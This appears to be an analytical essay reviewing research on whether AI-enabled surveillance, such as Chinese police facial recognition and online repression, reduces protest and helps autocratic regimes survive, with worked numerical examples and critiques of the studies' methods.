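Egypt may be an example of successful prevention. Dragu and Lupu note in *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* that no movement like the one in 2011 has emerged there under Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, whose government monitors the internet far more closely than Mubarak's did. But Egyptian security forces also killed hundreds of protesters in Cairo in August 2013, and those killings may have deterred people more than monitoring did.

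The model contains no economy, but one is easy to add. If g is the level of the government's tools for prevention and o is the level of the opposition's tools for organising, the same simple functions make the chance that the government falls o/(1 + go)². A crisis might double o, because angry people are easier to recruit, and halve g, because the government struggles to pay for staff and software. The starting values in this table are invented.

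| Chance the government falls | Weak surveillance (g = 0.5) | Strong surveillance (g = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times (o = 0.5) | 32% | 6% |
| Crisis makes recruiting easier (o = 1) | 44% | 4% |
| Crisis also halves g | 64% | 11% |

A crisis makes a government with strong surveillance slightly safer if it can keep paying for that surveillance, because it expects trouble and does more to prevent it. If the crisis also damages the surveillance, the risk doubles whether surveillance was strong or weak. The risk rises by fewer percentage points in the strongly monitored regime, but in relative terms its surveillance gives no extra protection in a crisis. Whether surveillance makes autocracies resilient depends heavily on whether they can afford to run it when money is short.

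Dragu and Lupu make several assumptions that favour the government. They treat the opposition as a single group, so nobody stays home waiting for others to protest first. They also treat the government as a single actor, so no minister or general can change sides. Finally, they assume that the only drawback of prevention for the government is the effort it takes, so even heavy prevention never turns a loyal citizen into an opponent.

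### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (*Journal of Democracy*) that preventive surveillance makes enemies for the regime because software cannot avoid accusing the wrong people. Any system that scores people for risk needs a threshold above which the police act. With a low threshold, the police catch most organisers but also punish many loyal citizens, and raising it to spare those citizens means missing organisers. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and argue that better AI cannot remove it.

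Software meant to identify protest organisers can flag mostly other people, mainly because real organisers are rare. In an invented example, a country has 50 million adults, of whom 5,000, or one in 10,000, are organisers. Software that flags 90 percent of the organisers and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else would flag 4,500 organisers and about 500,000 other people, so fewer than one flagged person in a hundred would be an organiser. The right-hand column of the table uses invented figures to show how a tighter threshold might work.

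| | Loose threshold | Tight threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of organisers flagged | 90% | 40% |
| Share of other people flagged | 1% | 0.01% |
| Organisers flagged | 4,500 | 2,000 |
| Other people flagged | about 500,000 | about 5,000 |
| Organisers missed | 500 | 3,000 |

Human checks would weed out the false alarms, but Anastasopoulos and Lian expect them to create a bottleneck and remove the speed that made AI attractive. The size of the bottleneck depends on how often the police run the search. At half an hour per name, checking 500,000 people takes 250,000 hours, or about 125 officers working for a year. A country of that size can manage this once, but doing it every week would take about 6,500 officers.

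They give two more reasons why the dilemma will persist. People adapt, by leaving their phones at home or inventing new slang, so software trained on past behaviour becomes outdated. Officials also distort data to please their superiors. Weber thinks live video and sensor data will let China's leaders bypass local officials' reports, but those officials can still misuse the systems they run.

China's covid health app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, and a red code could confine someone to their home. Some people got red codes by mistake and had no workable way to appeal. In 2022, after a corruption scandal set off a run on rural banks in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to protest. Depositors still protested that July, and the protest ended in violence.

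### How much do false alarms matter?

The arithmetic is right, but it describes a single round of checking. Suppose the police check the flagged people again, using different evidence, and that this check clears 99 percent of the innocent and keeps 90 percent of the organisers. About 9,000 names remain, of which 4,050 are organisers. A third check of the same quality leaves 3,645 organisers and about 50 other people. Real checks would do worse, because their mistakes overlap. If the first check flagged a woman because her brother is an activist, the second may well flag her for the same reason.

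Language models make such checks much cheaper. At the one to four dollars per person that Lermen and colleagues paid, a model could investigate all 500,000 flagged people for $0.5 million to $2 million. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice cites a Chinese fraud case in which an AI system traced 87 linked accounts and helped the police arrest nine suspects within three days, work that would normally take five or six officers two weeks. But fraud leaves a trail of bank transfers, while a person who might protest next month may have left no evidence.

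Lermen and colleagues also estimated that if only one account in 10,000 had a match to find, as in the example, their method would still find about 9 percent of the matches, and 90 percent of its guesses would be right. Applied to 5,000 organisers, that would mean 450 correct names and 50 wrong ones. But accuracy this high requires no more than about one false match per million accounts, and they tested only 5,000 accounts that had no match. Even with no false matches among those 5,000, the false-match rate could be as high as six in 10,000, which would give the police 30,000 false alarms along with the 450 organisers.

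Surveillance can also deter people without being accurate. Alison Sile Chen-Zhao, who studies AI and surveillance at the University of California San Diego, told Wang that it works as long as people believe someone is watching. The example supports her view, because the software is 90 times as likely to flag an organiser as anyone else, even though more than 99 percent of the people on the loose list are innocent. That difference matters to someone deciding whether to become an organiser, and the half million false alarms do not change it. Studies of facial recognition in Chinese localities have tried to measure its effect on unrest.

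The effect of the list also depends on how the police use it. Warning people by phone would annoy half a million of them and make many of them more careful. Jailing them would put one adult in a hundred in prison, and families would learn that loyalty does not protect them. A government can also direct its mistakes at people whose anger it does not fear. In Xinjiang the authorities detained Uyghurs on a mass scale using arbitrary criteria, and the rest of the country did not suffer the consequences. The calibration dilemma is much weaker there than it would be in Shanghai.

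Anastasopoulos and Lian agree that surveillance prevents protest largely through fear. They call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is looking. They think the bluff is fragile. People who hide their opinions from the police, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, also hide them from the ruler, who may mistake their silence for support. If people stay at home only because they think the cameras see everything, one public failure of the surveillance can make many of them bolder in the same week.

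### China in November 2022

In October 2022 a man protested alone on the Sitong Bridge in Beijing, like Ana in the imaginary crowd. He hung banners calling for elections and for the removal of Xi Jinping. The police detained him, and no crowd formed.

Six weeks later a fire in a high-rise in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people. Many Chinese blamed the strict covid lockdown. Within days thousands of people were protesting in several cities, including Shanghai, more than 3,000 kilometres from the fire. Observers think these were the largest protests against the government since 1989. Weber calls them a notable failure of a security system whose main goal is to keep large crowds from gathering.

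The software had little to detect because few of the protesters were organisers with a history of dissent, and many held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to search for. Nearly three years of lockdowns had given people all over the country the same grievance, and the fire made them all realise at once that others shared it. Everyone's threshold fell at the same time, so detaining a few people like Ben in the earlier example would not have been enough. A currency collapse or a sudden rise in fuel prices can also lower everyone's threshold at once.

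A crowd can surprise the police even when it is not hostile to the government. In 2024 tens of thousands of students in Henan began cycling 65 kilometres at night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng for breakfast. Officials had weeks to watch the rides, but the size of the crowds still shocked them, and they abruptly stopped the rides that November.

The government lifted most covid restrictions on 7 December 2022. The protests probably hastened the decision, although the economy and local administrations were already under strain. The authorities also detained or pressured some protesters and censored discussion of the protests.

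Surveillance worked much better after the protests than before them. Protesters in Beijing told the *New York Times* that officers phoned them within days and said their phones had been near the demonstration. One man had worn a balaclava and goggles and changed his jacket to lose the plainclothes officers following him, but the police were at his door the next day. A mask does not prevent this, because phone networks record roughly where each phone is and SIM card registers contain the owner's name. The police already knew the place and time, so they could start from a list of the phones that had been there, without having to predict anything or search the whole population.

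## Facial recognition and local unrest in China

Police quickly traced people who had protested in Beijing in 2022. It is harder to establish whether surveillance tools also prevent protests, because nobody can count the protests that never happen. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct attempt. It tests whether Chinese police buy facial recognition after unrest, whether the technology then reduces unrest, and whether police contracts help the firms that win them to develop new products. If all three are true, repression and innovation strengthen each other. The paper calls a stable arrangement of this kind an "AI-tocracy".

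### What they counted

Beraja and colleagues tracked unrest each quarter in Chinese prefectures, which usually consist of a city and the surrounding countryside. They counted 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020 using GDELT, a project that uses software to extract events from news articles around the world. In a typical quarter, only about 25 percent of the unrest was protest. Demands, such as calls for aid or a change of policy, made up 30 percent, and threats, such as threats to boycott something, made up 45 percent.

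The data on purchases come from 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019, narrowed to those won by any of 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial-recognition technology. Police forces and other security bodies signed 28,023 of these. In one, from August 2018, a municipal police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people, about the population of the whole province.

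Unrest was spread very unevenly across prefectures. The average prefecture had 2.4 events a quarter, but the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the numbers vary, was 18.5. A few places with a lot of unrest therefore strongly influence the results. The averages also imply a total of about 20,000 events, which does not match the 9,267 events, so converting the results into numbers of events gives only rough figures.

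### Police buy more after unrest

When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its police bought 0.20 standard deviations more facial recognition technology in the next quarter, or about 0.7 extra contracts compared with a quarterly average of 1.7. The result barely changed when Beraja and colleagues controlled for local income, population and government revenue. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest, rose sharply in the quarter after it and then faded, which suggests that police were reacting to unrest rather than preparing for it. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest.

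Unrest and facial recognition purchases could still have a common cause. A corruption scandal, for instance, might both provoke protests and bring in a new police chief who favors technology. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather to identify unrest unrelated to local politics. Bad weather can keep people from protesting or, when it does enough damage, give them a grievance.

They started with 18 weather measures, such as rain, wind and visibility, and all their combinations. They also recorded whether unrest was happening anywhere else in China that day, because weather affects protests only when people want to protest. They then used LASSO, a statistical method that picks the most useful predictors from a long list. The most useful was thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere. Using only the unrest that the chosen predictors accounted for, they estimated that a rise in unrest of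 one standard deviation led to 0.377 standard deviations more facial recognition, nearly twice the simpler estimate.

The 0.377 estimate comes from a single random division of the data, with one part used to choose predictors and the rest to estimate the effect. A different division gives a different estimate. When Beraja and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100 random divisions, the median estimate was 0.241, much closer to the simple estimate of 0.20. Police bought more after unrest under both methods, but 0.377 probably overstates how much more.

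The weather method also assumes that weather affects purchases only through unrest. That assumption could fail if storms led cities to buy monitoring systems, since the study counts contracts with "smart city" offices as security contracts. But weather alone did not predict purchases, which makes this problem less likely. It did not predict unrest well either, so the estimate depends heavily on combining local weather with unrest elsewhere.

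Research that measures local spending rather than the number of contracts supports the idea that police buy surveillance technology in response to unrest. Chinese localities spend more on digital surveillance after many protests, and much more after violent ones. The protesters' demands make no significant difference, so officials seem to be trying to prevent disorder in general.

### Does it reduce unrest?

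Comparing places that have a lot of facial recognition with places that have little would not answer this question, because troubled places buy more. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether the same push towards unrest had less effect where the police owned more of the technology. In simplified form, they estimated:

unrest = a + b(weather) + c(AI) + d(weather × AI)

This is the equation for regime collapse, with unrest in place of collapse and weather in place of the economic shock. Weather means the unrest that the weather model predicts for that prefecture and quarter. AI means all the facial-recognition contracts the local police had signed by the end of the previous quarter. If the technology makes a prefecture less sensitive to conditions that encourage unrest, d is negative.

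The table shows b and d for police facial recognition and three comparisons, all in standard deviations. The standard error measures an estimate's uncertainty, and researchers usually treat an estimate as distinguishable from zero only if it is at least about twice its standard error.

| What varies between prefectures | Effect of favourable weather on unrest (b) | Change in that effect per extra standard deviation (d) | Standard error of d |
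|---|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | 0.92 | −0.23 | 0.12 |
| Police facial recognition combined with cameras | 0.91 | −0.57 | 0.23 |
| Facial recognition bought by other public bodies | 0.94 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | 0.98 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

Weather that favours unrest raised it by 0.92 standard deviations where police had an average amount of facial recognition, and by 0.69 where they had one standard deviation more. The technology therefore reduced the effect of the weather by a quarter. The reduction was larger where police had also bought many cameras. Beraja and colleagues describe it as half, but it is about 62 percent by their figures. Cameras without facial recognition did not reduce unrest, which fits the idea that police gain little from more video unless they can tell who is in it.

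The last two rows are placebo tests. If unrest responded less to the weather because well-run local governments buy more technology of every kind, facial recognition in public hospitals, banks and schools should have the same effect, but it had almost none. If places became calmer after recent unrest, past unrest should weaken the effect of the weather, but it did not. Beraja and colleagues also found no sign that the result was due to local leaders with better prospects of promotion, who might work harder to prevent trouble.

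The equation's remaining term, c, is the difference that police facial recognition makes when the weather is average. It is close to zero, at −0.008. Because the weather variable is measured from its average, c is also the average effect across all prefectures and quarters, or roughly 0.15 fewer events a quarter. Unrest depended less on the weather in prefectures with more of the technology, but it was not much lower overall. For facial recognition combined with cameras, c is positive, at 0.25, so having more of both was associated with less unrest only when the weather was at least somewhat more favourable to unrest than usual.

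The technology may still reduce unrest, since places with more unrest buy more of it, which pushes c upwards and could hide the reduction. The weather method avoids much of this problem for d but not for c. *AI-tocracy* therefore supports the claim that facial recognition weakens the effect of weather shocks on protest better than it supports the simpler claim that facial recognition reduces protest. Beraja went further in MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, saying the result suggests that the technology is "effective in chilling unrest".

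### How strong the evidence is

The estimate for facial recognition alone is just short of statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Its margin of error runs from no reduction in the weather's effect to a reduction of about half. Adding all the economic controls raises the estimate slightly, to 28 percent, and makes it just significant. The estimate that includes cameras is more clearly significant, but its margin of error is very wide, from a reduction of about an eighth of the weather's effect to all of it.

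The most important placebo test is also less decisive than it looks. The estimated effect is sizeable for police facial recognition and close to zero for hospital facial recognition, but the difference is only about 1.5 times its standard error if the two estimates are treated as independent. The results favour the view that police use of the technology drives the effect, but they do not rule out a large contribution from something else that governments buying the technology have in common.

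The biggest problem is that police do not buy the technology at random. Only the weather is random in this design, so anything that grows along with police purchases could explain why unrest responds less to the weather. Concessions to workers are a good candidate. Where Chinese workers protest more, governments spend more on police, but courts and arbitrators also decide more disputes in the workers' favour. A city that buys cameras and settles wage claims in the same year may see less unrest because of the settlements. The placebo test on past unrest only partly addresses this, because it covers just the previous quarter, while a city builds up its technology, and perhaps its practice of settling claims, over years.

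Some critics also object that the study counts too many contracts as surveillance, because police departments and urban management offices also buy office supplies and repairs. Limiting the contracts to facial-recognition firms removes most such purchases, but some of these firms also sell other things. Some of the surveillance systems may also have worked badly. ChinaFile, a magazine about China, analysed some 76,000 procurement notices and found that the equipment was only partly coordinated at best and that its effectiveness was uncertain. If many systems sat unused, the study's estimate would be too small, because it treats them as working.

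GDELT's reliance on news reports is another weakness. In three Chinese megacities, social media recorded 115 times more protests than English-language international news and 74 times more than domestic news, according to *Protest Event Analysis Meets Autocracy* (2022). In Latin America, GDELT and ICEWS, a similar automated system, also rarely recorded the same protests. Hoffmann, Santos and colleagues, who used GDELT to find protests in six European countries, warn in *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories* that users cannot fully see the many steps used to process such data.

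Even if most protests go unreported, the estimates would be less precise but not biased, as long as the unreported share is the same everywhere. They would be biased if police with better technology also kept more protests out of the news, for instance by finding the people who talk to reporters. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors have generally not targeted local unrest, that Radio Free Asia's counts are very similar, and that the results hold separately for protests, demands and threats, which censors treat differently. These answers are reasonable, but the technology could still affect reporting of all three.

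Even if the estimate is right, good protest weather is much less dangerous to a government than an economic crisis. Weather mostly affects whether people with an existing grievance protest that week, and it varies between prefectures, so the police can concentrate on a few places. A recession can last for years and, like the covid lockdowns, give people all over the country the same grievance. Protests during China's recent economic slowdown are therefore a better test.

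The data also end in 2020 and cover one country with unusually good records and well-funded police. The technology has changed a great deal since. Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) describes an exposed tracking platform that labelled Sophia Yan, a former China correspondent of the *Telegraph*, "trackable". It held her passport number, her workplace and a chart of her associates, and had recorded her 78 times at a single intersection. Police in 2018 could do much less with a facial-recognition contract, so the estimate may understate what they can do now.

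### Better protest counts, and the people behind the cameras

The closest thing to an independent check is *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper presented in August 2026. It uses 136,330 protests with known locations instead of GDELT's 9,267 events. The researchers counted installed cameras, rather than cameras ordered, by running image-recognition software on 8.2 million street-view photographs from 577,637 places in China.

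Their results closely match those of Beraja and colleagues. Cities with facial recognition had fewer protests, and the difference was largest where cameras were densest. Cameras alone had no reliable effect on a city's total number of protests, but they did seem to move protests around. There were fewer protests within 200 metres of the most heavily monitored spots, possibly a few more between 200 and 400 metres away, and no effect beyond that. This would fit protesters seeing the cameras and walking a couple of streets further.

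The study uses a much larger and more precise set of protests, which makes it less likely that the earlier result came from gaps in news coverage. But it still measures facial recognition by what cities bought, and the city-level finding is an association, so cities that could afford the technology may have had fewer protests for other reasons.

China has a large workforce of neighbourhood agents, often called grid workers, who act on what cameras and software find. They visit households, report on residents and settle disputes. For *Under Watchful Eyes*, Guo (2024) interviewed some of these agents in Shaanxi province. Many neighbourhoods give each agent ten points a month and deduct two to five if a resident's complaint turns into collective action, and one for most other failures. Guo's statistical analysis links both agents and cameras to fewer protests. But only more agents made a complaint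 less likely to escalate into unrest, because an agent can promise to fix the problem or threaten the person complaining, which a camera cannot do.

Some Chinese cities also monitor their grid workers, tracking them by GPS and making them upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, identified these cities from 51,611 procurement contracts. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) reports that protests fell significantly in cities that did this. Zhang's explanation is that grid workers shirk tedious or risky work unless someone checks on them.

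His finding makes the results of *AI-tocracy* harder to interpret. A city that buys facial recognition may buy software for supervising its own staff at about the same time, so some of the apparent benefit of watching citizens may come from supervising grid workers. The two effects are hard to separate without a city that bought only one of the two technologies.

People may also get used to surveillance. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, used two pilot surveillance projects in China that coincided with national surveys. People complied more with the authorities when the surveillance was new, but the effect faded, and reinforcing the surveillance did not bring it back. Beraja and colleagues add up all past contracts, so a system from 2014 counts as much in 2019 as a new one. If people lose their fear of old systems, new systems have a larger effect than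 the average Beraja and colleagues estimate and old ones have a smaller effect, and police would have to keep buying systems to maintain the same overall effect. Complying with everyday rules is different from staying away from protests, though, and people who ignore cameras at a crossing may still fear them at a demonstration.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether surveillance saves money. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying facial recognition, which suggests that the technology replaces patrols. More of the new recruits had desk jobs, presumably to handle the results. But Xu (2020) compared Chinese counties that adopted digital surveillance at different times and found that it increased both public security spending and arrests of political activists. Both findings can be true, since a government that learns about more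 opponents has more people to pursue. In Xu's theory, better information lets rulers replace benefits for everyone with repression of the people they most fear. A government that did this before a recession would depend more on its police budget when revenue fell.

### Does repression feed innovation?

*AI-tocracy* also examines how government contracts affect firms' software output. Beraja and colleagues call a contract politically motivated if a police or security agency signed it after a quarter of above-median unrest. Within two years of their first such contract, firms registered about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 percent. About five of these were for commercial customers, such as shops. Output had not been rising faster at these firms beforehand, which is some evidence that the contracts caused the increase.

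One likely reason is that facial recognition improves when trained on large numbers of images, which the police have and private firms mostly lack. Contracts also bring money. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that the winners took business or talent from firms without contracts. The winners were also three to four percentage points more likely to begin exporting than firms that won other government contracts in similarly troubled places. This is a large difference, given that only about 1 percent of firms with politically motivated contracts exported at all.

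The comparison with other government contracts is less solid for software. Police contracts led to about ten more products than contracts with hospitals, banks and other public bodies, but after controlling for firm and contract size, the gap shrinks to about four, with a standard error almost as large. Beraja and colleagues think this adjustment removes too much, because police demand helps firms partly through bigger contracts. When they used the weather to identify unrest, the adjusted gap was again about four products and was statistically significant.

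It is also unclear how much of the benefit to firms depends on unrest. Police contracts in quiet places raised commercial output too, perhaps by somewhat less. Firms seem to benefit from police contracts in general, and unrest matters mainly because it makes the police buy more. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that most of the registered products were small improvements, and they do not claim that China's AI industry grew mainly out of repression or that its political stability depends mainly on AI.

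Other research suggests that repression can slow innovation as well as speed it up. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, conclude that authoritarian institutions generally harm research, because censorship restricts information and scientists are less free to choose their questions. Surveillance data can offset some of this harm in deep learning, the branch of AI behind facial recognition. The net effect depends on whether progress comes mostly from new ideas or from more data.

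Repression can also distort the data used to train AI. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023), a blog post about research by Eddie Yang, says that what Chinese citizens write in public reflects decades of censorship, not what they believe. Software trained on it is therefore likely to be bad at predicting what they will say in a crisis, when the government most needs to know. Facial recognition mostly avoids this problem, since people can censor their words much more easily than they can hide their faces. So control and innovation probably reinforce each other more in identifying people than in predicting unrest.

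Beraja and colleagues show that unrest leads to purchases and that purchases lead to more software. They do not show that the additional software, much of which is for shops and other businesses, makes the police better at preventing unrest. If facial recognition does reduce unrest, police have less reason to buy more, which could slow the loop. Purchases in their data did fall back within a few quarters of each episode. A government that fears future unrest might keep buying anyway. Foreign customers might too, since Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI after unrest of their own.

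## Cross-national evidence on protest and regime survival

The Chinese studies compare places under a single government, so they cannot show whether surveillance keeps governments in power. Showing that requires a comparison of countries. In the best-known comparison, Frantz and colleagues tested how digital repression in autocracies between 2001 and 2017 was related to protest, state violence and regime collapse. They found fairly good evidence that digital repression reduces protest, but much weaker evidence that it prolongs rule.

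### What the 2020 study measured

The index combines six expert ratings from the Digital Society Project. Four concern social media: how much the government censors political posts, how closely it monitors them, how often it blocks the platforms, and how many people use platforms that the state controls. The other two concern how often the government shuts down the internet and how much it filters websites.

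The index has no natural unit, but the average dictatorship scores 0.79 and the average democracy −0.51, so one unit is about three quarters of the gap between them. Few regimes' scores ever change by that much. Less than a fifth of the variation in the index comes from changes within regimes, and many regimes' scores hardly changed over the whole period.

Frantz and colleagues compared their index with two counts of internet shutdowns and found correlations of only 0.20 and 0.25. The two counts correlated with each other at 0.24. The index may correlate weakly with the counts partly because the counts include local shutdowns, such as those in Kashmir, while the experts rate each country as a whole. The index is therefore best read as informed opinion about how repressive a government is online, rather than as a reliable record of particular acts.

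### Fewer protests

To study protest, Frantz and colleagues matched each year's protests with the previous year's index across 88 regimes and 960 regime-years. They controlled for population, time in power, years since the last protest, use of online media, the general rise in protest over time, and the government's technical capacity to control the internet. They also included each regime's average on every variable, so the estimate depends on how a regime departs from its own average.

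A one-unit rise in digital repression lowered the chance of at least one protest in a year by 4 to 6 percentage points, from a base of 58 percent. It also reduced the number of protests. The reported drop of 6 to 10 percent is in a transformed count, the square root of the logarithm of the number of protests plus one, and understates the drop in actual protests. At the sample average, which corresponds to about one protest a year, the estimate implies roughly a fifth fewer protests.

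The size of the effect depends heavily on the statistical method. The 4 to 6 point estimate comes from a machine-learning method that does not assume straight-line relationships and shrinks estimates towards zero to avoid fitting noise. An ordinary linear model gives 13 points when it pools all regimes and 35 points when it compares each regime only with itself. Frantz and colleagues suggest the true effect may be between about 10 and 30 points, well above their headline figure.

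The direction of the estimates is more secure. Nearly every method produced a negative estimate, though two of the stricter ones narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and one model of protest counts missed it by a wide margin. Frantz and colleagues also added 20 more controls, one at a time. When they compared each regime with itself over time, the result weakened noticeably only after they added judicial independence or trade.

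Economic growth was one of those 20 controls, so digital repression is associated with fewer protests even among years with similar growth. But controlling for growth does not show whether digital repression prevents more protests in a recession than in a boom. Testing that would require an interaction between digital repression and growth.

Some of the missing protests may also have gone unreported, since the counts come from the news and shutdowns hamper reporters too.

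### Do regimes that repress more online last longer?

The sample for regime collapse covers 929 regime-years from 82 regimes and includes 35 collapses. Frantz and colleagues did not count the American overthrow of the Afghan and Iraqi governments, because no domestic opponent removed them. They controlled for income per person, the regime's age and technical capacity, online activity, and whether a military officer or an established party led the regime. The baseline risk of collapse was about 3.7 percent a year.

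| Method | What it mainly compares | Effect of one more unit of digital repression on collapse | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, pooled | Different regimes | About 1.3 points lower | Borderline |
| Machine learning, with regime averages | Each regime with itself | About 0.4 points lower | No |
| Probit | Different regimes | Lower | No |
| Probit with random effects | Different regimes | Lower | No |
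| Probit with regime averages | Each regime with itself | Higher | No |

A probit is a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. The 1.3-point effect in the top row would be large, about a third of the baseline risk. The estimate is about twice its standard error, right at the conventional threshold for significance, and Frantz and colleagues mark it as significant in one place and call it insignificant in another. They add that it would be clearly significant with twice as much data and the same patterns. But the same is true of almost any estimate that just misses the threshold, and it is disputed whether the patterns would stay the same.

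The pooled estimate reflects differences between regimes, such as whether China is safer than Mozambique, whereas the within-regime estimate reflects whether a regime such as China becomes safer after it increases digital repression.

Comparing regimes with each other can give a different answer from comparing each regime with itself over time. Suppose ten regimes have loyal armies and a 1 percent yearly risk of collapse, and ten have disloyal armies and a 6 percent risk. The regimes with loyal armies also spend more on digital repression, which has no effect on the risk. Comparing the two groups would make digital repression appear to lower the risk by 5 percentage points. Comparing each regime with itself would show no effect, because loyalty that stays constant cannot explain any change in risk from year to year.

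Most of the problems with the comparison within regimes push the estimate towards zero or above it. The index changes little within a regime, and some of that change is noise in the experts' ratings. Threatened governments step up repression, which makes repression look as if it endangers them. The estimate of 0.4 points is also imprecise. The data are compatible with a reduction of about 1.2 points, which would matter a great deal, and with a small increase.

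The estimates for the control variables are a reason to doubt the pooled result. Technical capacity is a government's ability to filter, regulate and shut down the internet, whether or not it does so. A one-unit rise in technical capacity was associated with a risk about 2 points lower between regimes and 0.9 points lower within them. Both estimates are statistically significant and larger than those for digital repression. Governments with enough skilled staff to regulate the internet probably do many other things competently, and that competence may be what keeps them in power. Technical capacity may also capture sophisticated surveillance that the six ratings miss. An established ruling party was associated with a risk about 3.5 points lower, nearly three times the pooled effect of digital repression.

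The estimated effect of digital repression on protest implies a smaller reduction in regime collapse than the pooled estimate of 1.3 percentage points. If digital repression lowers the chance of protest from 58 to 53 percent, a reduction of about 9 percent, and prevents collapses by protest at the same rate, the yearly risk of collapse would fall by less than 0.1 points, because protest brought down only 23 percent of the regimes that fell in this period. That is far too little to detect with 35 collapses. Even the largest estimate, a 35-point drop in the chance of protest, would lower the yearly risk of collapse by only about half a point. If the pooled estimate is correct, digital repression must either be especially good at stopping the most dangerous protests or protect regimes in some other way, perhaps by exposing disloyal insiders.

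Heavy digital repression does not guarantee survival. Tunisia's regime, which fell in 2011, had the third-highest average digital repression score of the 89 regimes that Frantz and colleagues plot, behind only North Korea and Turkmenistan. The top 20 also included four other regimes that fell: Egypt's a few weeks after Tunisia's, Sudan's in 2019, and Bangladesh's and Syria's in 2024.

### From 10 years to 25

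Frantz and colleagues write that the typical dictatorship governed for about a decade between 1946 and 2000, and for almost 25 years since then. They call this increase evidence that digital repression has played a role, although they found almost no effect when they tested the same regimes over time.

Technology cannot explain most of the change, because the data end in 2017 and a regime founded after 2000 could have lasted 17 years at most. A typical length of almost 25 years must come mainly from regimes that were already old when the internet arrived. Of the 89 regimes in the plot, 70 began before 2000. Saudi Arabia's dates from 1927 and Oman's from 1741. These regimes had survived the Cold War and its end, which had removed many weaker ones.

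Regimes founded in the digital age fell more often than older ones. Nineteen of the 89 began in 2000 or later, and 11 of those had fallen by 2017, after an average of less than five years. Of the 70 older regimes, 25 fell. The comparison is biased against the new regimes, because young regimes are always fragile and any that fell before 2017 had to be short-lived. But it undercuts the idea that digital tools could keep a government in power for 25 years.

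Some of the increase in autocracies' durability is real. About 3.6 autocracies fell per year between 1946 and 2000, and about 2.4 per year from 2001 to 2017, a drop of a third. Much of the drop reflects the decline of coups, which facial recognition did not cause. Decolonisation also created dozens of fragile governments in the earlier period, and military juntas, which tend to be short-lived, have since become less common. In 2000 only 6.7 percent of the world's people used the internet (Kuznetsova and Tolbert 2023, *Modelling temporal dynamics*), so online repression can hardly have protected many rulers at the start of a period in which they were already lasting longer.

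### More violence as well

Frantz and colleagues compared yearly changes in digital repression with yearly changes in torture and political killings, and found that they rose together. They were testing whether digital repression reduces the need for violence, by stopping opposition early, or makes violence easier to use, by identifying targets for the police. In Egypt, their example, the government installed software on dissidents' phones from 2016 that revealed their files, locations and contacts, and it arrested at least 33 opposition figures as a result.

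In the same study, increases in digital repression predicted more violence the following year. The estimates for violence predicting later digital repression were also positive, but smaller than their standard errors. Violence may therefore lead to digital repression too, but these data cannot show it. Both scores came from the same survey project, so experts who dislike a government may have marked it down on everything. The result held with four other measures of violence, two of them based on reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department, though its size varied widely.

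Surveillance and internet shutdowns seem to go with different kinds of violence. *Repression in the Digital Age* (Gohdes 2024) argues that a threatened government can either let people online and watch them or cut them off. The Syrian government did both, in different places and at different times. Good Authority's *In dozens of countries governments rely on internet shutdowns to hide repression* describes an analysis of over 65,000 deadly government attacks on Syrian civilians from 2013 to 2015. Government forces tended to kill selected people where the internet was left running, and killed more indiscriminately where access was restricted. Gohdes adds in a CPH Tech Policy Brief that online surveillance mattered less in places where the government already had agents on the ground, which suggests that it partly replaces informers.

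The pattern appears to extend beyond Syria. *Internet Outages and State Repression* (2022), a lecture on 168 countries from 2017 to 2020, reports more state violence in countries and years with internet outages. In November 2019, Iran's government shut down the internet for a week while security forces attacked protesters across the country. Gohdes interprets the shutdown partly as an attempt to hide the killing. In Syria, though, she estimated how many deaths went unrecorded and found no sign that blackouts concealed them.

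None of this evidence shows that shutdowns cause violence. A government facing an uprising has reasons both to cut the internet and to shoot at crowds, and it would probably do some of each even if it did not do the other.

It is even less clear that shutdowns work. GNET's *Manipulating Access to Communication Technology* (2022) found little research on whether they achieve governments' stated aims. Egypt's government cut off almost the entire country from the internet on 28 January 2011, and Mubarak resigned two weeks later. A shutdown also stops the government from reading what its opponents write online, and that surveillance might have prevented the next protest.

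### The internet as a tool for protesters

Studies of internet access and protest have produced conflicting results. Kuznetsova and Tolbert describe two of the main studies. Nils Weidmann and Espen Geelmuyden Rød studied 1,564 cities in 61 countries from 2005 to 2012 and found that more internet traffic was associated with less protest in autocracies. Kris Ruijgrok studied more than 130 countries from 1990 to 2013 and found that having more internet users was associated with more protest in autocracies, but not in democracies.

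The findings conflict partly because the studies used different measures. Internet traffic reflects where the infrastructure is, whereas the number of users reflects how many people can be reached. The studies also covered different periods, and Kuznetsova and Tolbert suspected that the effect of internet access on protest had changed over time. They used protest counts for 151 countries from 1990 to 2020 and split the period at 2010. Before then, each additional percentage point of the population online was associated with about 0.3 more protests a year in a country halfway along the democracy scale. After 2010 the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

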